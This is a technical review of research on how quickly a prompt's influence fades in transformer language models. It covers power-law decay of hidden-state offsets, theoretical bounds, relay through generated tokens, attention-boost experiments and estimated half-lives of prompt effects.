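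### The late slowdown in Qwen

A single exponent can hide changes in the rate of fading, so Xiang also calculated a local exponent from the slope between each pair of neighbouring windows. In the deep layers of trained Pythia, these local exponents showed no consistent trend up to 1,920 tokens, apart from a bump between tokens 128 and 256, so one power law describes the fading in those layers reasonably well.

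The trained Qwen models behaved differently towards the end of the text. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the local exponent over the last doubling, from about 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, ranged from 0.23 to 0.57 across layers. The first layer kept 85% of the offset over that doubling, compared with the 60% per doubling implied by its overall exponent of 0.74. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first two layers kept fading fast, while layers 3 to 27 slowed to exponents between 0.38 and 0.53. Xiang does not interpret two of those layers because their signal was too close to the sampling noise.

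Xiang ruled out several possible causes of the slowdown. It remained after the correction for having only eight continuations. It also remained when both prompts began with the same extra token, so an attention sink that differs between the prompts can't be the cause. Changing the structure of the continuation text did not affect the slowdown either.

The uneven decline in attention to the prompt best explains how the offset faded in the first layer of the smaller model. Both fell fastest between 512 and 1,024 tokens, and they slowed at the same time. The offset varied more than the attention weights, so the value vectors must contribute too. This explanation doesn't extend to Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the offset's decline slowed only in the deeper layers and Xiang did not measure attention.

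The slowdown makes long extrapolations unreliable. From 2,000 to 100,000 tokens, an offset would shrink to about 10% of its size if α is 0.6, but only to about 21% if α is 0.4. The measurements stop at 2,048 tokens, which is too early to tell whether the slower rate continues or is one phase of an oscillation.

### An earlier measurement with swapped words

There is some independent support for a power law. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped one word in a 600-word sequence for another plausible word. They then recorded how much each unit of the smallest GPT-2 changed at every later position. Averaged over many swaps and scaled to 1 at the swapped word, the change at distance n followed

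change(n) ≈ c·(n + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)·e^(−bn)

The first term is a power law, the second is an exponential, and c sets the balance between them. In layer 6 the median b was about 0.7, so the exponential term roughly halved with each position and was below 0.1% of its initial value after ten. What remained beyond that came from the power law. The power law's median exponent a fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, and its share c rose from 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh. LLaMA, a larger model, also shifted from exponential towards power-law decline in deeper layers, though the two decay rates changed little.

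This resembles Xiang's pattern of exponents near 1 in early layers and lower exponents in later ones. GPT-2's final value of 0.51 is close to the 0.52 to 0.57 for the average squared offset in Pythia's deep layers, but the models, quantities and fitted curves all differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Most of the GPT-2 sequences were ordinary prose with the punctuation removed, so the text after the swapped word stayed on the same subject. Slow, power-law fading is therefore not just a result of following a prompt with an unrelated Wikipedia article.

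The two studies' results for untrained networks seem to conflict. Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that a swapped word had the same influence at every later distance, whereas Xiang found a slow decline. The position of the changed material may explain much of the difference. If attention is spread equally over all tokens so far, a token at position 300 has a weight of 1/300 when it first appears and 1/400 a hundred tokens later, a drop of a quarter. A 30-token prompt at the start loses over three-quarters of its share in the hundred tokens that follow it.

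In the later layers of the trained GPT-2, a word's influence faded with distance and also dropped at the boundary between sentences, even though Skrill and Norman-Haignere had removed the punctuation and capital letters that mark one. They found the same kind of drop in LLaMA. A smooth curve averaged over many texts can thus hide these drops in any particular text, and 500 tokens of short sentences might weaken a prompt's trace differently from 500 tokens of long ones.

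### Distance from the end of the prompt

Monitoring software would need a measure that works on a single run, without a second prompt for comparison. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, proposed one called the Fatigue Index. At each generated token t it combines three signals:

FIₜ = 0.40·φ_A(Aₜ) + 0.35·φ_E(Eₜ) + 0.25·φ_D(Dₜ)

Aₜ is the last layer's attention to the first 64 tokens of the prompt (or to all of it, if shorter). Eₜ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely the model spreads its prediction. Dₜ is the drift, defined as the distance between the current hidden state and the state at the last prompt token:

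Dₜ = ‖hₜ − h₀‖

Each φ converts its signal to a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty grows as attention falls, as entropy moves outside a fixed range of 3.8 to 5.0, or as drift increases.

Marwah and colleagues tested whether the index could pick out the most repetitive quarter of 7,405 answers by OPT-2.7B to questions from the HotpotQA dataset. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from that quarter gets a higher value than one from the rest, where guessing gives 0.5. They report an AUROC of 0.95 in the abstract, 0.978 in the main text and 0.976 in the results table. For drift alone, they report 0.951 in the text but 0.929 in the table.

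Whichever figures are right, the index detects repetition well. But entropy alone scored 0.954, and Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive text tends to have low entropy anyway. Attention to the prompt scored 0.31, which means its link to repetition was the reverse of what the index assumes, yet it carries the largest weight. They defend the weighting by arguing that attention reflects instruction following, which the test did not measure. They also state that the index doesn't cover instruction drift unless it shows up as repetition. None of the answers ran beyond 120 tokens.

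Drift compares hidden states at two different positions, which hold different tokens and feed different predictions. The distance between them would grow even if the model retained the prompt perfectly, so drift does not measure how far the model has moved away from its prompt.

A toy example with two coordinates shows the problem. The first coordinate represents the topic of the text, and the second represents the language the prompt asked for, with +1 for French and −1 for English. At the end of the prompt, the state is (0, 1) after the French instruction and (0, −1) after the English one. Later the topic has changed, and the states are (5, 1) and (5, −1). Drift is 5 in both runs, but the prompt offset, the difference between the two states, is still 2. If the instruction had left no trace, both states would be (5, 0), drift would be about 5.1, and the prompt offset would be 0. Drift therefore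 barely distinguishes complete retention of the instruction from complete loss.

The same objection applies to comparisons between models. Marwah and colleagues found that drift grew at broadly similar rates across nine models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. This similarity is not evidence that the prompt's trace fades as fast in larger models as in smaller ones.

### Larger models and real instructions

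Xiang ran all the offset measurements on one laptop, and no replication has appeared. Xiang describes the measurement code as publicly available in the abstract, but writes in an appendix that it has yet to be released. The models measured had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were only pretrained, with no further training to follow instructions.

The choice of prompts may limit these findings even more. "It was raining in Paris today" is irrelevant to a Wikipedia article about something else, so a well-trained model would gain little by retaining it. A rule such as "never give medical advice" applies to every later sentence, and instruction tuning trains models to follow such rules. An instruction's trace could therefore fade more slowly. Xiang's preliminary run on the model's own output doesn't settle this, because those prompts were story openings too.

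Studies of larger chat models have tracked related quantities over conversations, without holding the text fixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and a Llama model. It projects the average hidden state of each reply onto a direction representing the model's default assistant persona, and lower values mean the reply is further from that persona. All three models moved away from it in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI, while Llama was most stable on writing tasks. The decline depends so much on the subject that length alone can't explain it. The measurement also can't distinguish the prompt's fading influence from the effect of a conversation that encourages a different persona.

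*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) tested a model playing the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, under four prompts that gave it different amounts of detail about that user. The assistant's side followed the original conversations. At layer 11, the hidden states' projection onto a "user role" direction declined over the conversation under all four prompts. A demographic profile produced the highest average projection (−1.65, compared with −1.69 for a prompt that gave only the user's goal) but also a steeper decline. This could be a prompt's effect wearing off, but the simulated user's messages differed between conditions, so the hidden states may just reflect different text.

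Hidden states can also depend on whose words the model is processing. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares an ordinary run with one in which an intervention kept the model close to its assistant persona. The two runs' projections onto the assistant direction differed clearly during the model's replies but were nearly identical on the user's messages. If the persona is missing during the user's messages and returns in the next reply, a weak trace at one position doesn't show that the information is gone. The paper suggests that later replies may recover it by attending to the stored keys and values of earlier ones.

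## How generated tokens pass the prompt's influence on

In every layer after the first, the prompt's influence fades more slowly because generated tokens pass it on to later tokens. The size of this effect depends on the number of layers and on training.

### How relay builds up from layer to layer

Suppose two runs have different prompts but the same continuation. In the first layer, any difference that token 500 of the continuation picks up must come directly from the prompt, in proportion to the prompt's share of that token's attention.

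After the first layer, every continuation token carries a small difference. The difference is largest in the tokens just after the prompt, which had little else to attend to. In the second layer, token 500 attends to both the prompt and the continuation so far, so it also picks up an average of the differences in the continuation. The third layer averages over tokens that have already received relayed information. A network with L layers allows up to L − 1 rounds of relay.

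Xiang expresses this as an inequality. Let δₗ(t) be the length of the prompt offset after layer l at the t-th continuation token, and let P be the length of the prompt. Then

δₗ(t) ≤ K₁·δₗ₋₁(t) + (K₂/t)·Σⱼ δₗ₋₁(j) + K₃·P/t, with j running from 1 to t

The first term is the difference that token t already had, which the layer may amplify. The second is relay, an average over the continuation up to token t. The third is what the token picks up directly from the prompt. K₁, K₂ and K₃ depend on the network's weights but not on the length of the text.

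Relay slows the decline because an average over the whole continuation includes the early tokens, where the difference is large. After the first layer, the difference at token j is at most proportional to 1/j. At token 1,000, 1/j is 0.001, but its average over all 1,000 tokens is about 0.0075. Over t tokens, the average is roughly (ln t)/t. Averaging again gives about (ln t)²/(2t), so each round of relay adds at most one factor of ln t.

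### A limit on the prompt's influence

Repeating this argument through all L layers gives Xiang's main theorem:

δ_L(t) ≤ C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

In big-O notation, this is O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t). Any fixed power of log t eventually grows more slowly than t, so the offset goes to zero as the text grows, however many layers relay the prompt's information.

The theorem covers transformers that use softmax attention, normalise vectors before each part of a layer, and use either rotary position encodings or no position encodings. It also requires that the vectors being normalised never get close to zero length, because normalising a very short vector would enlarge a small difference between the two runs.

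Xiang couldn't derive this last condition from the architecture and instead checked it on sequences of about 1,000 tokens. In trained Pythia-160m, the shortest vector limits the magnification to about 8.5 times. One step in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B comes much closer to violating the condition, and there the same calculation allows a magnification of nearly 170 times.

The theorem also limits how much the prompt can change the next-token probabilities once the text so far is fixed. Total variation measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities the two runs assign to any set of tokens. This difference shrinks at least as fast as the same expression, so the prompt's influence given the text also eventually vanishes.

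For trained networks, neither limit is useful at the lengths Xiang measured. The constant C can grow exponentially with depth, and it contains the same worst-case factor as the bound on attention share, so the theorem would rule nothing out until the text reached billions of tokens. The theorem's limit also approaches a 1/t decline slowly. In a 12-layer network, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lowers it by only 26%, whereas 1/t would halve it. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 in the deep layers of trained models are consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't predict them.

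The limit on next-token probabilities also applies only to individual steps, and small influences can add up over many steps. Suppose the prompt changes the probabilities at token t by 0.1/t. These changes add up to about 0.23 between tokens 1,000 and 10,000, and another 0.23 between 10,000 and 100,000. The sum grows without bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out a cumulative effect of the prompt over a long output. It doesn't prove there is one either, because changes at different steps could cancel out.

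### A network simple enough to solve

To find out whether the logarithms are real or just a product of the proof, Xiang solved a simplified network exactly. Every head spreads its attention equally, each layer multiplies what it picks up by a fixed gain gₗ, and the two prompts differ by the same unit vector at every position. The inequality then becomes an equation:

δₗ(t) = δₗ₋₁(t) + gₗ/(P + t) · (P + Σⱼ δₗ₋₁(j))

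Before the first layer the offset is zero, so δ₁(t) = g₁·P/(P + t), which is dilution alone. Putting this into the equation for the second layer gives

δ₂(t) = P/(P + t) · [g₁ + g₂ + g₁g₂·Σⱼ 1/(P + j)]

The sum is close to ln((P + t)/P). If both gains are 0.5, the offset is therefore about P/(P + t)·[1 + 0.25·ln((P + t)/P)]. The 1 in the brackets comes from the two layers attending to the prompt directly, and the logarithm comes from relay. For a 100-token prompt:

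| Tokens after the prompt | Offset with relay | Offset without relay | Relay's part of the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 15% |
| 900 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 9,900 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 54% |

Both versions of the offset go to zero, but relay accounts for a growing share of what is left. With more layers, higher powers of the logarithm appear, up to (ln t)^(L − 1). So the logarithms in the theorem do occur, at least in networks with uniform attention.

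The model describes one family of untrained networks well. Xiang fitted it to the fading in untrained Pythia-1b, using one gain and one overall scale for each layer. The model explained at least 99% of the variation in each of the fifteen layers. The first layer's fit implied a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, while the real prompts averaged 25.7. The estimated gains fell from 0.66 in the first two layers to 0.02 in the fifteenth, perhaps because each layer adds to a hidden state that has already grown.

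The first layers of untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B did not fit this model, even though attention there is spread just as evenly. Xiang suspects this is because a Qwen layer applies attention first and then processes each position separately using the result, whereas a Pythia layer does both in parallel. No comparable model of trained networks exists yet.

### The advantage of coming first

Earlier theoretical work described the same routes through the network but did not address how fast a prompt's influence declines. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied how sensitive the last token's final hidden state is to each input token. The term "over-squashing" comes from research on graph neural networks, where it means the loss of information when too much of it has to pass through a bottleneck. In a transformer, the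 bottleneck is the last token's final hidden state, which has to hold everything that affects the next token.

Their bound adds up all the routes from an input token to that state, each weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have many more routes than later ones. With three layers and five tokens, 15 routes lead to the last position from the first token, three from the fourth, and only one from the fifth. Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as independent of the input and replace each normalising step with a constant. Xiang's theorem holds without these simplifications and also gives a rate at which the influence of a fixed-length prompt declines.

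The two theories can seem to contradict each other. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the output of an infinitely deep network depends only on the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for attention-only networks, where the weight on every token except the first falls exponentially with depth. Yet Xiang proves that the influence of the opening tokens vanishes.

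A formula in Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, resolves this. It gives the influence of each position on the last token after H layers of uniform attention, leaving out the residual connections that carry each token's own vector forward. Adding it up over the first P of n tokens gives

prompt's share of influence = (P/n) · [1 + u + u²/2! + … + u^(H−1)/(H−1)!], with u = ln(n/P)

For a 100-token prompt in a text of 10,000 tokens, this share is 1% after one layer, 6% after two, 32% after four and 90% after eight. As layers are added at a fixed text length, the case studied by Barbero et al. and Wu et al., the bracket approaches n/P and the share approaches 100%. As the text grows with the number of layers fixed, the case studied by Xiang, the share goes to zero. Xiang's limit is the relevant one for a chatbot, because its number of layers is fixed and its conversation grows.

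Real networks have residual connections, which preserve much of each token's own content and so weaken the pull towards the start. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated the strength of these connections in pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each position influences the next token. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions were far closer to the measured influence than predictions from attention alone (an average distance of 0.09 instead of 0.62). The measured influence was often U-shaped, highest at the start and end of the text.

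These models are much larger than Xiang's, but the main measurements used texts of only 256 tokens. The measurements also compare positions within texts of a single length, so they can't show how the influence of the opening tokens changes as a text grows. They do suggest that an instruction at the start has an advantage over the same instruction in the middle.

Barbero and colleagues saw a similar advantage in Gemini 1.5. The model was better at returning the first digit of a long string of ones that began with a zero than the last digit of a string that ended with a zero. It began to get the last digit wrong when the string was around 300 digits long.

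They also warn about numerical precision. In Gemma 7B, adding one more digit to a string of about 50 repeated digits changed the final hidden state by barely more than the smallest difference the number format could represent. Commercial systems often use low-precision formats, in which rounding could erase a small prompt offset. Xiang did all calculations in 32-bit precision and so did not test this possibility.

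### Separating relay from direct attention

Xiang measured relay in Pythia-160m by splitting what each attention head adds to the hidden state into a direct part, which comes from prompt tokens, and a relayed part, which comes from continuation tokens. Subtracting one run from the other and summing over layers gives the direct and relayed components of the offset. Together, these components reproduced the measured decay exponents to within 0.06 at every layer and training stage tested.

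In untrained networks, the prompt's long-lasting trace is almost entirely relayed through generated tokens. Relay accounted for 73% of the squared offset at around token 1,000 in layer 2, and for 97% in layer 11. The relayed component hardly faded in deep layers. Its decay exponent was 0.18 in layer 2 and 0.01 in layer 11, while the direct component's was about 0.7 throughout.

After training, the split is much harder to interpret. In layers 6 to 11, the direct component had an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed component about 0.2, yet their sum faded with an exponent of about 0.6. A sum can fade faster than both of its parts if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the direct component is 10 and the relayed component is −4 at token 100, exponents of 0.4 and 0.2 would reduce them to 4.0 and −2.5 by token 1,000. Their sum would fall from 6 to 1.5, an exponent of 0.61.

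Some of this cancellation is an artifact of how the method counts relay. Attention weights sum to one, so if a head gives 6% of its attention to one prompt and 5% to the other, the continuation gets 94% in one run and 95% in the other. The method counts that difference as relay even if the continuation tokens contain no information about the prompt. It attributed 2% to 3% of the squared offset to relay in the first layer, where real relay is impossible. The error could be larger in deeper layers, so the decomposition can't measure how much of a trained network's memory of its prompt depends on relay.

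### When training weakens relay

The decomposition is easier to interpret early in training. Most of the early speed-up in Pythia-160m's forgetting came between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion training tokens), when the exponent in layer 11 rose from 0.41 to 0.68.

Over the same period, relay began to lose information. By step 512, the exponent in layer 11 had risen from almost zero to 0.38 for the relayed component and from 0.68 to 0.83 for the direct component. Training had weakened relay, but relay still accounted for 88% of the squared offset in that layer at around token 1,000.

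The offset in layer 1, which has no relay, kept fading at its original rate until step 1,000. The faster forgetting had already begun by then, so a change in the first layer can't have started it. The attention sinks can't have started it either, because they also came later.

Attention in the deeper layers became uneven over the same training steps. This may explain the first change, because heads that average over all earlier tokens pass on every trace of the prompt, while more selective heads pass on only part of what those tokens contain. But the two changes could also have a common cause, and the evidence comes from a single training run of one small model.

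### Cancelling dilution

If dilution causes the fading, cancelling it should preserve the prompt's trace. Xiang tested this by adding a bias to the attention scores of every prompt token except the first:

bias = s·ln((P + t)/P)

At full strength, s = 1, the bias multiplies a prompt token's weight by (P + t)/P. For a 100-token prompt, this factor is 2 after 100 generated tokens and 10 after 900. If all tokens would otherwise get equal weight, the prompt's share becomes (P + t)/(P + 2t), which is 67% after 100 tokens, 53% after 900, and approaches 50% as generation continues.

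In untrained Pythia-160m, this removed most of the decay, lowering the exponent from 0.71 to 0.10 in layer 1 and from 0.35 to 0.06 in layer 11. The formula predicts roughly the 0.10 that remains in layer 1. For a 30-token prompt, the boosted share still falls from about 82% to 51% over the measured range, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1.

In the trained network, exponents that had been between 0.56 and 0.98 fell to between 0.11 and 0.29. Xiang compared this with a placebo, the same boost applied to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The cost is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The results for layer 11 were:

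| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | α, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 0.59 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Over a tenfold increase in distance, the offset keeps 22% of its size without the prompt boost, 33% with the boost at half strength, and 56% at full strength. Boosting the prompt clearly slowed the decay more than boosting other text (the placebo), even where the placebo raised perplexity more. Lowering the exponent to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6% with the prompt boost and by 10.3% with the placebo.

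How much the boost raises perplexity also depends on whether the prompt is relevant to the text. In a preliminary run on three hand-written scenes, the full boost raised perplexity by 14% on unrelated human-written text but by only 8% on text the model had generated from the prompt. Xiang also tried using the boost to make chat models follow their instructions for longer.

### Is dilution necessary for forgetting?

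Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the measured forgetting, because the forgetting disappears once the boost compensates for the dilution. This is convincing for untrained networks, because their attention is close to uniform, the boost cancels a known quantity, and the small decay remaining in the first layer matches the arithmetic.

For trained networks, the conclusion is too strong. The uniform boost left some of the decay in place, and only the version tuned separately for each head removed it completely. That version overcorrected and raised perplexity by at least 140%, and by as much as 376% in some tests. Xiang acknowledges that a network this far from its normal operation may not compute the same way as the original.

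The boost shows that extra attention to the prompt is enough to preserve the trace. Even if the boost had no drawbacks, it wouldn't show that dilution is necessary for losing the trace, because a large enough increase in attention could make up for almost any cause of fading. If training speeds up forgetting by weakening relay, as the early checkpoints suggest, a strong direct signal from the prompt would hide that loss even though dilution hadn't caused it.

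The placebo also slowed forgetting, so it doesn't settle the question. In layer 6, at full strength, it lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34, about half the reduction from the prompt boost. Xiang's explanation is that the boosted text came right after the prompt and had already absorbed information from it. If so, the placebo strengthened relay, and relay still matters in the trained network. But a general disturbance of the model could also account for part of the effect. A placebo much later in the text, where the tokens carry less information from the prompt, would help separate the two explanations.

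The mild boosts are better evidence because they leave the model close to normal. At half strength, the exponent in layer 6 fell from 0.56 to 0.31, compared with 0.48 under the placebo, and perplexity rose by less than 3%. Dilution is therefore probably a large part of why the prompt's influence fades in this 160-million-parameter model. Finding out how much of the rest is due to weakened relay would require changing relay without changing attention to the prompt.

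## Whether the prompt's effect on the next word has a half-life

A trace of the prompt in the hidden states matters to a user only if it changes the next token. If that effect had a half-life, a developer could calculate how much of a system prompt's influence was left at any point. With a half-life of 100 tokens, a quarter would remain after 200 tokens and about a thousandth after 1,000. The calculation works only if the decay is exponential, meaning that each new token removes the same fraction of the remaining influence.

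The closest thing to a measured half-life comes from the 100-token poems that Marklová and colleagues rescored under other prompts.

### The gap at each token of a poem

The request to rate the poem had changed Llama-3.1-8B's token probabilities by 0.034 on average, and the reworded writing request by 0.010. Marklová and colleagues also averaged these changes at each position across all the poems, and found that both gaps shrank as the poem went on. They described the shrinkage with the formula

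y = a·e^(−bx) + c

Here x is the position in the poem, a is the size of the part that decays, b is its rate of decay, and c is a floor that the gap never goes below. They left out the first few tokens, where the gap varies a lot, and fitted positions 10 to 100. Refitting on 10,000 random resamples of the poems gave the 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Writing and rating prompts | Two writing prompts |
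|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0427 (0.0299–0.0463) | 0.0052 (0.0035–0.0114) |
| b | 0.0083 (0.0071–0.0181) | 0.0096 (0.0029–0.0919) |
| c | 0.0016 (0–0.0165) | 0.0058 (0–0.0085) |
| R² | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Half-life, ln 2 / b | 84 tokens (38–98) | 72 tokens (8–242) |

Marklová and colleagues don't state half-lives. Those in the last row are calculated from their values of b and apply only to the part of the gap above the floor. For the two writing prompts, the interval is too wide to be useful. A second run did not reproduce the 84-token estimate for the writing and rating prompts, though that estimate looks usable on its own.

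### The same prompts, run again

The second run used four writing prompts and three rating prompts, with the same model and topics. Across the twelve pairs of a writing and a rating prompt, b ranged from 0.009 to 0.057, or half-lives from 77 down to 12 tokens. The original pair, which was among the twelve, again had an average gap of 0.034, but its b was now 0.021, giving a half-life of 33 tokens instead of 84. Its floor rose from 0.0016 to 0.018.

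Marklová and colleagues call the behaviour of b and c "relatively chaotic" and decline to conclude that any kind of prompt fades faster or levels off lower. Some of the chaos probably comes from the formula, because b and c can compensate for each other. Over 90 tokens, a slow fall towards zero looks much like a faster fall towards a floor. The six pairs that used poems from the two shortest writing prompts are consistent with this. Three have half-lives of 69 to 77 tokens and floors of 0.004 to 0.007, while the other three have half-lives of 27 to 39 tokens and floors of 0.018 to 0.025.

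The prompts also seem to matter. Poems written for a chattier request ("Hi, my kid wants to listen to a poem about X…") gave half-lives of 14 to 18 tokens. For one of those pairs, the interval is 14 to 22, well below 84.

The two runs also give opposite results when extended to longer texts. The first run's curves would cross at about token 270, after which rewording the request would matter more than replacing it with a request for a rating. Marklová and colleagues accept that the curves might meet. In the second run, the floor is 0.018 for the original writing and rating prompts and 0.007 for the two writing prompts, so those curves would not meet.

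Four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same general decline. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and EuroLLM-9B, the gap for the rating prompts approached the gap for the rewordings, as it did in Llama. The two gaps did not converge in gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Instruction tuning alone can't explain this difference, since Mistral-7B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned.

### Why a power law has no single half-life

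In the deeper layers of trained models, the hidden-state difference between two prompts shrinks roughly as t^(−α), with α near 0.6. If the effect on next-token probabilities follows the same law, it halves whenever t grows by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is about 3.2 for α = 0.6. Starting from token 100, the effect would halve by token 317, again by token 1,008 and again by token 3,200. These halvings would take 217, 691 and 2,192 tokens.

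A half-life fitted to such a curve depends mostly on where in the text the measurement falls. At token t, a power law is falling by a fraction α/t per token, which matches an exponential with a half-life of

t·ln 2 / α

For α = 0.6, the apparent half-life is 12 tokens at token 10 and 116 tokens at token 100. The half-lives from the rating prompts all lie within this range, so a power law, which has no fixed half-life, could have produced values of this size. The same law would appear to have a half-life in the thousands of tokens if it were measured between tokens 1,000 and 10,000.

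Marklová and colleagues chose the exponential because they assumed that each new token removes a roughly constant fraction of the prompt's remaining influence. But as attention spreads over more tokens, each new token takes a smaller fraction of the prompt's share than the one before, and Llama's rotary position encoding adds no fixed penalty for distance.

### What 100 tokens can't settle

The table below extends three curves beyond the measured range. The first two are exponential fits for the original writing and rating prompts. Marklová and colleagues don't list *a* for the second run, but *a* = 0.038 reproduces the average gap of 0.034. The third is a power law with α = 0.6, with tokens counted from the start of a 25-token prompt, and is scaled to match the second curve at token 10.

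| Token | First run: 0.0427·e^(−0.0083t) + 0.0016 | Second run: 0.038·e^(−0.021t) + 0.018 | Power law: 0.412·(t + 25)^(−0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 25 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.018 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.018 | 0.0016 |

Between tokens 10 and 100, the power law stays within about 0.001 of the second run's exponential, while the two runs differ by up to 0.008. The power law is about a third of that exponential at token 1,000 and about a tenth at token 10,000. We can't tell from an experiment that stops at token 100 which curve a long conversation would follow.

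Longer texts would make it easy to tell an exponential from a power law. Between tokens 128 and 1,024, an exponential with a half-life of 84 tokens and no floor falls by a factor of about 1,600, while a power law with α = 0.6 falls by a factor of 3.5. Xiang's measurements cover that distance, and in the deep layers of trained Pythia they are close to a power law. But they are measurements of hidden states, which are only loosely linked to token probabilities. Rescoring texts of several thousand tokens under two prompts would answer the question directly.

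Even that might not identify the exact formula. For untrained networks, Xiang fitted the decay with both a power of log t divided by t and a more complicated function from the relay model, and the two fits were indistinguishable over roughly a thousand tokens.

The measure could also create part of the trend. Marklová and colleagues average the absolute change in the probability of the sampled token. If that probability is 0.01, it can't fall by more than 0.01. So if the words of a poem become more or less predictable as it goes on, the average change can grow or shrink even when the model relies on the prompt as much as before.

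### If the effect levels off

For a system prompt, whether c is zero may matter more than how large b is. With the second run's values, the gap starts at about 0.056 and halves after 64 tokens. It never falls to a quarter of its starting value, because about a third of the original effect is permanent. A system prompt that behaved this way would keep changing the probability of each new token however long the conversation became.

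There is some evidence for a floor. In seven of the twelve writing and rating pairs, the interval for c excludes zero, and the gemma and Qwen results also suggest a floor. In five of those seven pairs, the fitted curve had almost flattened by token 100, but poems of that length can't show whether it would stay flat. If the true decay is a power law, the fitted formula will have a floor simply because power-law decay slows over time.

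The rewordings also have floors, from 0.007 to 0.018. Since they ask for the same thing in different words, a floor can't be taken as a measure of an instruction's lasting effect. Perhaps only the amount by which a prompt's floor exceeds a rewording's should count, which is about 0.011 for the original prompts in the second run. Any noise in the calculated probabilities would also raise the floor, because absolute differences can't cancel out.

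A permanent floor on the prompt's effect would contradict Xiang's bound on next-token probabilities in any network that meets the bound's conditions. But in trained networks the bound takes effect so late that the prompt's effect could plateau for longer than any real conversation lasts.

### Image prompts and a half-life of 35 tokens

Models that describe pictures allow a second test of the prompt's effect on the next token, because an experimenter can remove the image and keep the text. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, using captions written by the model LLaVA. At each token, they compared the next-token distributions with and without the image using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. As the caption grew, the distance fell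 and the model named more objects that weren't in the picture.

Their method for correcting this contains what looks like a half-life. They assume that the image's hold on the prediction decays as e^(−λt), and they set λ to 0.02, which gives a half-life of about 35 tokens. But they did not fit λ to the measured decline. They tried several values and compared how many objects the corrected captions invented:

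| λ | Implied half-life | Invented objects, as a share of all objects named |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 8.0% |
| 0.001 | 693 tokens | 7.3% |
| 0.02 | 35 tokens | 5.8% |
| 0.03 | 23 tokens | 6.2% |
| 0.1 | 7 tokens | 7.2% |

The best λ is the one that corrects the captions by a useful amount. A different correction method would have a different best λ even if the image's influence faded at the same rate, so 35 tokens is not an estimate of that rate.

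Later work confirms the decline but doesn't give a half-life. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, used the same distance and again found a steep fall. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) reports a different measure of dependence on the image, averaged over each half of the output. From the first half to the second, the average fell from 0.39 to 0.07 in the model LLaVA and from 1.13 to 0.41 in the model Shikra. These figures imply half-lives of about 20% and 34% of the output's length if the decline is exponential with no floor, but two averages per model are too few to test that assumption.

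A model writing a caption also needs its prompt less as it describes more of the picture, which may not be true in a conversation. Once the text mentions a kitchen, the next few words are easy to predict without the picture. Favero and colleagues point out that a falling distance is harmless if the caption already contains everything relevant. Anand and colleagues found that late in a caption the earlier words matter at least as much as the image, so they designed their correction to remove important words as well. A standing rule still applies after the model has followed it, so its effect may fade at a different rate.

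### Half-lives counted in turns

Other published figures count turns of conversation, and some use a threshold other than one half. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) defines a "Privacy Half-Life" for personal details that a user mentions at the start of a chat. This is the number of unrelated turns before the rate at which the model reveals the detail falls to 10% or less of its initial value and stays there. Under exponential decay, reaching 10% would take 3.3 ordinary half-lives.

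The reported value is 7 for all three models tested, but it should not be quoted as a half-life, because the conversations had at most six unrelated turns and 7 is the number assigned when a model never reaches the threshold. The measurements show no reliable decline over those six turns. They also don't separate what a model remembers from what it refuses to reveal. GPT-OSS-120B revealed email addresses in 78% of probes and credit card numbers in none, though both were equally available in the text.

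Survival curves, which show how many conversations are still going at each turn, do have a halving point. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of instruction following over many turns, half of the best models' conversations had ended by around turn 15, and half of the other models' by around turn 10. This median time to failure doesn't measure how strongly any one instruction still acts, because topics and instructions keep accumulating. The halving point also can't be used to predict later losses, because the rate of loss varied, with the steepest losses around turns 4–5 and 11–12.

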